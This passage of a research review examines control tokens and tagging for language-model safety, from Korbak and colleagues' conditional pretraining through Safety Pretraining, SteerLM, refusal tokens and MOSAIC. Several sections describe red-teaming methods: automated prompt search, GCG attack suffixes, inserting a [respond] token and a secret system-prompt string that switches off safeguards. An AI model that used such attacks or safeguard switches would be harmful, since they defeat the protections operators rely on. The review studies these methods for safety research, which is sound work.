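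After ten rounds, the average prompt in the pool was up to ten times less effective against the tagged models than against the plain ones on toxicity and personal information. According to Korbak and colleagues, the tagged models still had much lower scores then than the plain ones had after one round. Filtering was also among the most robust methods.

Unlikelihood resisted the toxicity attacks best, by a wide margin. The top prompt against it drew responses with an average toxicity score of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. Korbak and colleagues confirmed the result on a fixed set of provocations, so it didn't depend on the search for attack prompts. But the same model did very badly on LAMBADA, and it may have become harmless partly by becoming a worse language model. On personal information, with the same α, unlikelihood was the least robust method.

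The averages also hide some bad individual cases. These are the scores of the most successful prompts that the team lists:

| Task | Plain training | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the worst prompt for the tagged model produced a worse score than any prompt listed for the plain one. The personal-information prompt was a list of invented email addresses. A score of 0.058 is one item every 17 characters, about the length of an address, so the model was presumably continuing the list. It followed the context even though the good tag signalled text without addresses. The worst Python prompt put ten assignments on one line, and the scorer for that task counted the prompt as well as the response, which inflates the score.

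With every method, the attacks' scores rose from round to round and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth and last. Korbak and colleagues accept that their models are not safe in every setting. Their results show that tagging makes a given level of bad behaviour take more effort to find, but a patient attacker may still find it.

### Tags throughout, or fine-tuning at the end?

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues compared this with early tagging. They took plain models 50% and 90% of the way through pretraining and used the remaining tokens to fine-tune them with each of the five score-based methods, so every model saw about the same amount of text.

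Tagging from the start gave the best scores on all three tasks, with clear gaps on toxicity and personal information. The model with tags throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, or about one every 770 characters. Fine-tuning on the second half of the data gave 0.0018, or about one every 560, and the short run at the end gave 0.0023, or about one every 430.

Korbak and colleagues attribute that last figure to fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", which cannot be right because that is the entire training budget. They describe the short run as 300 million tokens in their setup and 330 million in their figure captions. A tenth of 3.32 billion is 332 million, so "3.3B" is almost certainly a slip for 330M. Korbak repeats "3.3B" in his thesis. In the same passage of the paper, they describe early tagging as two to three times more effective than the short run, but 0.0023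 divided by 0.0013 is about 1.8.

Red-teaming produced similar results. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds against the model trained with tags throughout to reach the score it got after one round against a fine-tuned model.

Korbak and colleagues explain the gap with what they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour from the outset is easier than forgetting bad behaviour later, but they admit that they have no strong evidence for it. A simpler explanation may be that the model trained with tags throughout got more feedback. It had scores for all 3.32 billion tokens, while the fine-tuned models had them for half or a tenth as many, so the main comparison changes both the timing and the amount of feedback. A fine-tuned model also has to learn what two new tags mean. Korbak and colleagues saw a notable drop in both behaviour and ability over the first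 100 million tokens after adding the tags, which is almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

This fine-tuning also wasn't much like what companies do, because it used the same web text as pretraining and no hand-written examples of good answers. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results weren't competitive with their supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the study whether early tagging beats reinforcement learning done well. The size of the fine-tuning runs, however, favored fine-tuning in the comparison. Even the short run took up 10% of the training budget, while the examples of ordinary practice that the team cites used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

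### The scorer as judge

All of the study's findings about behaviour depend on the three scorers. For each task, the same scorer labelled the training text, helped choose the thresholds, guided the attacker in red-teaming and rated the finished models. If Detoxify misses some kind of abuse, the tags, thresholds and attacks miss it too. The study includes no human ratings that could have revealed such a gap. The tests of ability don't depend on the scorers, so the evidence that tagging does little harm to language understanding is more independent than the evidence that it improves text.

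How much this matters depends on the task. A style checker applies written rules, so a line that passes follows the rules it covers. Detoxify's estimate is a less direct measure of what people care about, but a thirteenfold drop is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. The personal-information score is the hardest to interpret, because a model can lower it without protecting anyone, by mentioning fewer towns and companies, and because an invented address counts the same as a real person's.

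### Cost and the debate on the forum

Scoring billions of tokens takes compute, and several readers on LessWrong asked how much. One guessed about 10% of the compute used for training if a previous-generation model did the scoring, and less with a small classifier. Korbak and colleagues replied that a compact scorer would need only a fraction of the compute used for pretraining, and that developers can label the data once and reuse the labels in every later run. Reinforcement learning can't reuse scores this way because it has to score new text each time.

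The reply is convincing for large models, but less so for the small ones in the experiment. Detoxify is built on a network of 124 million parameters, the same size as the models being trained. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model on a token takes a third of the computation of training it on that token, so scoring would have added about a third to the training computation. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same scorer would add less than 0.1%. A scorer for something subtler than rudeness would presumably have to be larger.

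Another reader worried that tagging builds a switch for bad behaviour into the model. Korbak and colleagues had tried the bad tag and found that the model tended to write toxic text, though not always, since 95% of the training sentences carried that tag. They had not systematically compared what the model could do under each tag. The reader suggested deleting the bad tag before release, and the team added that one could also block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Neither measure would remove what the model had learned from the text, and someone with the weights could try to find the tag's embedding again.

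In the forum post, Korbak and colleagues go further than in the paper and suggest that conditional training is less likely than reinforcement learning to go badly wrong in more capable systems. They compare it to quantilization, a proposal for agents to pick at random from, say, their best 5% of actions instead of searching for the single best one. Similarly, text that scores far above the threshold gets the same good tag as text that scores just above it. The model also can't influence its own training data, because people wrote all of it in advance. And since the model still imitates human text, its behaviour should stay recognisable to people, at least as long as its prompts resemble the training data.

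These arguments are plausible, but the team presents them as hypotheses, and the experiment hardly tests them because a 124-million-parameter model that continues web pages doesn't make plans that could go wrong. Korbak and colleagues also concede that tagging would probably need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant, and they propose it as a way to reduce the reinforcement learning needed afterwards. One reader who later returned to the post thought the work more important than before, having grown more concerned about conflicts between what a model learns in pretraining and what developers teach it afterwards. The same reader still put the chance that its general ideas would prove necessary for humans to flourish at 1 in 5,000.

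Someone also asked whether the results would change with billions of parameters. Korbak and colleagues answered, "We're not sure," but added that the steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that larger models would benefit too. The Fresh Start Hypothesis also suggests they might. Larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, so bad habits from pretraining might be harder to remove and tags during pretraining more valuable. But the finding about forgetting comes mostly from models that forget by accident while learning something else, and it may not hold when the training is designed to make them forget.

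## Does tagging work in larger models, and when in training should it start?

Later researchers have tested tags in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, around ten times as large as those of Korbak and colleagues. Their results suggest that tagging unsafe text still makes a model harder to provoke into producing it, though they usually combined tagging with other changes to the training data. The best time to start tagging depends partly on whether the software that generates text from the model uses the tag.

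### Early tests at larger scale

Google used toxicity control tokens in PaLM 2, one of the leading language models of 2023. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what Google had published about the model's training data. Google named its toxicity scorer, Perspective, but didn't give the threshold for calling a text toxic or the unit of text it scored, so outsiders can't reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer found tagging practical, but it's poor evidence of how much the tags helped.

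In the same year, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tried tags written in ordinary words in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. Their MEDA method adds a toxicity score such as "toxicity: 0.1" to each training text, and their INST method adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Users can then start a prompt with the non-toxic label to get non-toxic text from the trained model. The researchers report that MEDA cut the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%, with no loss on five standard language tasks.

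*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, the score fell from 41 for an ordinary model to 22 with MEDA and 19 with INST. The labels made almost no difference on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic completions, where the ordinary model scored 31 and the labelled models scored 28 and 30. The labelled models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

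### A tag scattered through unsafe text

For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Two programs scored the web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model prompted with written instructions, and the other was a small classifier that the team trained on examples scored by an OpenAI model. The team used the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Automatic scorers can make odd mistakes. One that the team tested and rejected gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4, citing a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

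The team used the scores to change the training data in several ways:

- A language model rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child.
- Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.
- A language model turned those dialogues into articles about why the conduct is wrong, which the team calls moral education.
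- Unsafe passages received a tag.

The tag is a special token whose name reads "potentially unsafe content". Software inserts it at random positions amounting to 5% of an unsafe passage, so a passage of 2,000 tokens gets about 100 copies. Safe passages get none. The loss covers these tags like any other token, so the model learns to predict them. It can't know which positions the random draw will pick, but it can estimate whether the passage is of the kind that gets tags. The loss is lowest when

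p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far)

If the text so far makes it 40% likely that the passage is unsafe, the tag should have a probability of 2%. Software can read the tag's probability while the model writes, without adding a tag to the text.

Korbak and colleagues' software put the good tag before the text, and the model then wrote what usually follows such a tag. With Maini and colleagues' tag, the model writes first, and the probability it gives the tag serves as a warning about where the text is heading. The LessWrong post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* had already suggested using Korbak and colleagues' bad tag this way, by recording its probability just before blocking it.

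Because the tags are placed at random, an unsafe passage has only a 0.6% chance of running for 100 tokens without one (0.95¹⁰⁰). A run of 100 untagged tokens is therefore strong evidence that a passage is safe, so a perfectly trained model would give the tag a lower probability as an untagged answer grew, even if the answer was harmful. An alarm set at a fixed probability, say 1%, could then miss harm that comes late in a long answer. Comparing several possible answers of the same length largely avoids this problem, since the probability falls in all of them.

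### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues' method of generating text makes just such a comparison. Ordinary beam search writes several versions of an answer in parallel, called beams, and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search adds a check on the tag:

1. The software extends each beam with each of several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended version, the model computes the probability that the tag would come next.
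3. The software discards the half of the versions with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the most probable of the remaining versions as the new beams and goes back to step 1.

The check always keeps half the versions, even when all of them are harmful or all are harmless. It also looks only one token ahead, so it can't rule out a harmless opening that leads to a harmful ending. It needs more computation than ordinary beam search because the model has to process every extended version. With ten beams and ten possible next tokens for each, the model processes 100 versions per step instead of ten.

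### How much of the gain came from the tag?

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a model produces an unsafe answer. Right after pretraining, the rate was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for their own. They then trained both models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought the rates close to zero. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even harmless training like this can weaken a model's refusals, and the ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%.

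These are the rates after the mathematics training, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one above:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Rewritten text then cut the rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. (Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain, but by their figures it brought the smallest of the three.) The tags account for roughly another 12 points of the reduction, more than any other single step.

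Maini and colleagues don't make clear whether the 8% figure for the tags relies on Safe Beam Search. If it does, some of the gain comes from extra computation during generation, and a provider who generated text in the usual way would see a smaller gain. The researchers also added the tags last, to data that already contained the rewriting, refusals and moral education, so the comparison doesn't show what the tags would do alone.

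Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. The attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, roughly 9 points below the ordinary model's 38.8%. They conclude that tags must be added during pretraining. But elsewhere in their paper "standard pretraining" means unchanged web text, so the late-tagged model had probably also missed the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. A fair test of timing would give the early-tagged and late-tagged models the same data apart from the tags.

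The safety measures seem to have had little effect on ability. The average score over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unchanged web text and 42.9% with the rewriting, refusals and moral education, although the team's table has no row for the tagged model. The team also tested for over-refusal with 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't. They found no increase, though they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction.

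### From the start, or after a fifth of training?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model's data included the rewritten text, refusals and tagged text from the start. Others trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and another trained only on safe text throughout. The team also trained a series without tags.

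They compared Safe Beam Search with ordinary sampling, which picks at random among the ten likeliest next tokens and makes no use of the tag's warning. The starting point that gave the safest model depended on the method:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
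| Under optimised attacks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The optimised attacks use GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model comply.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that Safe Beam Search benefits from early tagging because it needs accurate tag predictions, and a model that has seen tags throughout training has had more practice at making them. Ordinary sampling doesn't need those predictions, and they hypothesize that it may benefit from a later start because a model that already has a good grasp of language may take in the safety material more deeply. The GCG results don't fit the first hypothesis well, since early tags should help Safe Beam Search there too, and Sam and colleagues call the advantage of a later start surprising.

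The comparison also changes the amount of safety material as well as its timing. A model that starts at 60% gets this material during only the last 240 billion of its 600 billion training tokens, while one that starts at 0% gets it throughout. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more safety material didn't consistently make models safer. But there could be an optimal amount, and too many refusals might do harm. Varying the timing while holding the amount fixed would separate the two effects. The error bands come from repeated sampling, so they don't show how much the results would change if the team repeated the pretraining.

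A best start at 20% need not contradict Korbak and colleagues' Fresh Start Hypothesis, which favours teaching good behaviour from the outset. The models that started late had seen only safe text until then, so they had little bad behaviour to unlearn. The study shows when to introduce harmful material with safeguards, but not how long a developer can train on raw web text before adding tags.

Starting early did little harm to helpfulness. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with ordinary requests. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more often but gave better answers when they did comply. The average ability score was 37.2% for the model that started earliest and 36.1% for the model trained on safe text alone. Most of that gap comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. Maini and colleagues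 found no such gap on the same test, so the effect may not be reliable.

The team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell safe from unsafe text from a model's internal activations alone. The probes did best on models that had tags from the start. Without tags, starting earlier helped only slightly. This is good evidence that the tags change how a model represents harmful text. However, the probes' task is close to what the tags train the model to do, because their labels come from the same scoring scheme that determines where the tags go.

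### Should developers keep bad text or remove it?

In both studies, training only on safe text was a poor way to make a model safe. Li and colleagues found something similar without using tags. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, so that 4chan made up 0% to 25% of the data. After pretraining, they steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 internal components away from a direction associated with toxicity.

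| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% from 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

Without steering, the 4chan data made the model more toxic. But with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and better at predicting ordinary text. It was also less toxic than the models with MEDA and INST labels on both toxicity tests. When the team used direct preference optimization instead of steering, the 4chan data lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5, but it made little difference with supervised fine-tuning.

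Li and colleagues explain this through the way a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features became much less entangled as the team added examples of them. By analogy, a model trained on little abusive text may store toxicity close to unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from toxicity would damage those concepts too. More examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own.

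Above 10% 4chan data, however, the steered models became more toxic again. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more than the clean model's. Against GCG attacks, strong steering lowered the success rate to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, but with only 200 prompts that gap could easily be chance. The benefit also depends entirely on the steering, so anyone who can switch it off has a more toxic model than one trained on clean data.

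This last problem is the main argument for removing bad text, especially when the danger comes from the model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the model withstood attempts to restore dangerous abilities by fine-tuning ten times as well as the best post-training safeguards.

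Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computation. The filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams but did not get noticeably worse in other subjects, except slightly in biology.

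After training in refusal, this model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. That is the opposite of what we would expect if a model needs to see bad text to learn how to respond to it, but Rathi and Radford argue that it doesn't contradict the toxicity results. A model without medical training can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Abuse mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model that has seen little of it has no such clue. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted to allow one and refuse the other would have trouble.

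The evidence favours keeping some bad text in the training data when the aim is to change how a model behaves, and removing it when the aim is to keep the model from knowing something. Tagging suits the first aim better because the model still learns what the tagged text says. The usefulness of tagging hazardous biology depends on whether a token can keep that knowledge out of the model's answers. The evidence for keeping bad text comes from three studies of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and two of those studies share authors and training data.

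### Judging the model's own continuations

Another option is to keep the unsafe text as context but train the model on a better continuation. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) call this self-improving pretraining in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a paper from Meta. They split documents into chunks of 128 tokens. Each chunk has up to three kinds of candidate: the original text, a rewrite by a stronger model, and up to 16 continuations by the model in training. A language model judges the candidates for safety and quality. In the main version, training makes the best candidate more likely relative to the worst. The context before the chunk may still be unsafe, so the model practises turning a bad passage in a better direction. Good tags after bad ones should teach the same skill, but only where people happened to write such a recovery.

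Tan and colleagues first continued training an existing model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same unsafe data lowered it to 75.5. One model judged the training candidates and a different, larger one graded the results, so these scores are somewhat more independent than Korbak and colleagues' were.

In models trained from scratch, safety rose from 85.2 to 97.5, though training on the rewrites without the judge already reached 96.7. The judge mattered more for quality. The rewrite-trained model's text lost to a reference model's in all but 1.6% of comparisons, while the best version trained with the judge won 32.4%. A model can also score high on safety while producing useless text. One model trained on its own unjudged continuations wrote strings of words that were safe but meaningless.

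The judge has to score new text throughout training, and the model has to write up to 16 continuations per passage, so the method needs more computation than tagging. Tan and colleagues didn't compare their method with tags, so we don't know whether the extra computation makes the model safer than tagging would.

### Do frontier developers use tags?

Google has disclosed that it used tagging in PaLM 2. Developers' accounts of newer models tend to describe filtering instead. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its developer's safety work as filtering for sexual content and personal information, followed by safety training. A developer can filter the worst text and tag some of the rest, so a report that mentions only filtering doesn't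 rule out tagging.

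## Can tokens set a model's behaviour after pretraining, and be combined?

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so they can't tag its pretraining data. They can still add control tokens, either by fine-tuning the model on tagged answers or by learning a few new input vectors while leaving the model unchanged. The operator can then adjust the model's behaviour by changing a token or a number. Several controls can work at once, but the evidence suggests that developers need to train them to work together.

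### SteerLM: asking for scores

In 2023, the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant was reinforcement learning on human ratings. The trained model had fixed habits, and an operator who wanted a funnier or more formal assistant had no setting to change. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, put the ratings in the model's input instead. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, described each answer with a line of text such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9", with scores from 0 to 9 on seven attributes. The training had four steps:

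1. One model learned to predict the scores of an answer from 48,800 conversations with human ratings.
2. That model scored the answers in the training data, including a larger collection without such ratings.
3. A second model learned to write each answer from the prompt and the scores.
4. The second model wrote new answers with quality set to 9. The first model scored them, and the second trained on them with the scores they had actually earned, much as in one round of Quark.

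When the model is used, the operator sets the scores. With quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0, GPT-4 gave the larger SteerLM model, with 43 billion parameters, 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total score on 80 questions. Fine-tuning on the human-rated conversations without any scores gave 79.7%, and adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%, so the scores account for most of the gain. Twelve human judges also tended to prefer SteerLM, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. SteerLM's answers were 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

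The settings were not very precise. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 moved the average Perspective score only from 0.063 to 0.104. With humour at 6 or lower, the model answered a request for a joke by claiming not to know any. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original training explicitly makes the answers match the requested scores. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers to each request and uses a KL loss to pull the model towards the distribution that the scorer implies:

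p(answer | scores, prompt) ∝ p(answer | prompt) · p(scores | prompt, answer)

This uses Bayes' rule in the same way as the good tag, but with a list of scores instead of a single verdict. SteerLM may also be sensitive to its implementation. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested a version that differed from the original SteerLM in both scoring and training. That version drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity.

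### Refusal tokens: a threshold the operator can move

In SteerLM the operator writes the control text, whereas in *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) the model writes the token itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that began with [refuse] or [respond], so the model learned to start each answer with a token showing which kind would follow. The training data mixed general conversations with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse.

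Before the model writes any of its answer, it gives [refuse] a probability. The operator chooses a threshold T, and the software starts the answer with [refuse] if

p([refuse] | prompt) > T

A lower T produces more refusals. In another version, each of five reasons for refusing has its own token, so the operator can adjust the refusal rate for each reason separately. The reasons include safety, missing information in the request, and questions that treat the model as a person.

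An invented example shows why separate tokens help. Suppose that a model has one refusal token for safety and another for questions that need live data, and gives them these probabilities:

| Request | Safety token | Live-data token | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | 0.96 | 0.00 | Refuse |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.30 | 0.00 | Answer |
| Is my train running late? | 0.00 | 0.20 | Refuse |
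| Who wrote *Emma*? | 0.00 | 0.01 | Answer |

With a single refusal token, the four probabilities would be roughly 0.96, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses the bomb request but can still invent an answer about the train. At 0.15, it refuses both but also refuses the programming question. No single threshold works, because the programming question has a higher refusal probability than the train question. With separate tokens, the operator can keep the safety threshold at 0.5 and lower the live-data threshold to 0.1, and the model then handles all four correctly.

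A logit bias can have the same effect as a threshold. If there are only two tokens and the software always picks the likelier one, a threshold of T is equivalent to adding ln((1 − T)/T) to the score of [refuse], which is about 2.2 for T = 0.1.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. They report F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed and mistaken refusals. Training with the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut mistaken refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%, even without setting a threshold. But the benefit depends on the model. With Mistral, F1 rose by only 0.003 and mistaken refusals increased.

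When the model had a separate token for each reason for refusing, lowering the threshold to 0.1 for the two reasons it most often missed raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946. Mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%, compared with 22.8% when the same threshold was applied to a single refusal token. However, Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

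The token influences the answer but doesn't determine it. In one test, the model refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had written [respond]. On a different set of prompts, blocking the refusal token reduced refusals of unsafe requests only from 90.5% to 63.5%. This gives some protection if an attacker inserts [respond], but it also limits how far an operator can reduce refusals. The operator also can't read the threshold as a refusal rate, because the rates implied by the model's probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, so finding a good threshold requires testing.

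### Secret tokens for whole policies

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, use tokens to switch between styles of response. They had Qwen3-8B write three answers to each risky prompt: a safe and helpful one, an unfiltered one and a flat refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on all three, giving each type of answer its own random string in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. In a further version, the operator supplies a second token alongside the first to select American or Chinese content rules.

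In the safe mode, the model's safety score fell by 3.8% under jailbreak attacks, compared with an average of 21.5% for other models. Si and colleagues used their own classifier for the scoring, though it agreed with a manual check in 97.5% of 2,540 cases. The unfiltered mode, which they intend for internal testing, is a more serious concern because anyone who learns its string and can write to the system prompt can switch off the safeguards.

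### MOSAIC: a few vectors for each rule

An operator may need many more combinations than that. A service might have to block gambling in one country, and alcohol and horror for children everywhere. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, designed a system for such cases that leaves the model frozen, so that none of its parameters change. For each category of forbidden content, they learn a handful of vectors of the same length as a word's embedding. Software puts the vectors for the active categories in front of the user's request x:

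[z(alcohol), z(horror), x]

The model processes these vectors like word embeddings, but they don't correspond to any entry in its vocabulary. An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the five vectors for each category have 20,480 trainable numbers in total. The fine-tuning that Peng and colleagues used for comparison trained 33.6 million numbers.

For a request in an active category, the training target is a fixed refusal. For any other request, the model should answer as if the vectors were absent, so with S as the set of active categories the loss is

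L = L_LM + λ · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | z(S), x) )

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on a good answer. The KL term compares the frozen model's predictions without the vectors to its predictions with them, token by token, and penalises changes to answers that the vectors should not affect.

The vectors also have to work in combination. K categories can form 2ᴷ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five categories and 1,023 for ten. Peng and colleagues group the combinations by size, give each size the same number of examples, and divide those examples evenly among the combinations of that size. With five categories and 100 refusal examples for each, every size gets 500 examples, so each of the ten pairs gets 50.

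This keeps the amount of data manageable but spreads the examples thinly. Twenty categories form 184,756 different sets of ten, and the same rule would allow 2,000 examples for sets of that size. Nearly all of those sets would have no examples, and the operator would have to hope that the vectors still worked together.

### How well did MOSAIC work?

The tests covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, using requests that mainstream models normally answer. GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one and with four active categories:

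| Method | Correct refusals, one active | Over-refusal, one active | Correct refusals, four active | Over-refusal, four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| ORPO | 79.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% | 28.7% |
| SFT | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, two vectors | 99.8% | 7.1% | 100.0% | 5.9% |
| MOSAIC, five vectors | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Like DPO, ORPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, MOSAIC with five vectors refused correctly at least 99.3% of the time. Its over-refusal rate fell from 8.4% with one active category to 2.9% with four.

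MOSAIC and SFT are practically tied on correct refusals. The difference of 0.4 points is about two requests out of 500, since the test set has about 100 requests per category. The gap in over-refusal is larger, but some of MOSAIC's advantage there may come from its loss function, because the SFT baseline had no KL term.

Over-refusal also fell as more categories became active. Peng and colleagues suggest that richer combinations help the model learn a more precise boundary. A simpler explanation is that the test gets easier. The model should answer neutral requests and those on inactive sensitive topics, and the number of inactive topics falls from four when one category is active to one when four are. Over-refusal fell with SFT too, which fits this explanation.

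The vectors did little harm to general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8B model scored 0.552 without them and 0.551 or 0.552 with them, while the 3B model lost about one point. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly.

### Combinations that were not in the training data

Peng and colleagues do not report testing combinations that they had kept out of training. Their closest evidence comes from a version in which they trained each category's vectors separately, and it suggests that learned vectors don't combine well by default. When they combined these vectors, correct refusals apparently dropped to around 50% with two categories and 33% with three. Those are the rates one would expect if only one category's vectors took effect at a time, and the researchers say that one set tends to dominate.

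They also added categories to a system that started with two, without retraining the existing vectors. Correct refusals stayed at 99.3% or higher and over-refusal at 4.2% or lower. An operator can therefore extend the system without starting again, though this is different from using a combination that no one has trained.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of requirements not seen in training in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They learned one vector for each of 15 simple requirements, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. The same frozen model serves as the teacher, which is given the requirement in words, and as the student, which is given the vector instead. Training adjusts the vector so that the student's predictions match the teacher's.

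They then froze those vectors and trained an "and" vector, which goes between two requirements, on pairs drawn from 11 of the requirements. Radevski and colleagues report that it also worked for pairs involving the other four, and for three requirements at once. The vectors did better than written instructions, especially on unseen combinations, and using vectors and instructions together worked best.

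This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to MOSAIC. The four held-out requirements already had trained vectors, and only their combination with the "and" vector was new. The task also differs, because a short answer in Spanish has to meet both requirements, whereas a model with rules against alcohol and betting should refuse a request that breaks either one.

### Words, symbols or vectors?

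A written instruction is the easiest control to create, and anyone can read it. It did badly in the MOSAIC tests, but the model had not been trained on that instruction, while the methods it was compared with had been trained on the task. The instruction also took up about 100 tokens per category, compared with at most five vectors for MOSAIC. Radevski and colleagues found that for a single requirement, a vector was only about as effective as an instruction.

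Castillo and colleagues ran a fairer comparison of words and symbols. They fine-tuned the same 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same conversations in two ways, once with the desired topic or style as a written instruction and once with a SteerLM-style list of features and levels. The written instruction had the stronger effect. The researchers then attacked both by adding text to the user's request to cancel the control. This is how much of its effect each control kept:

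| Control | Automated prompt search | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 85% | 69% |
| SteerLM-style list | 73% | 82% |

Neither was clearly more robust. Training mattered more, since written instructions to two stronger models without this fine-tuning kept only 26% and 19% of their effect under the prompt search. A separate control channel that users can't write to kept 92%, but Castillo and colleagues had to build it into a new model from the start of pretraining. MOSAIC's vectors share the input with the user's text, and Peng and colleagues didn't test them against such attacks.

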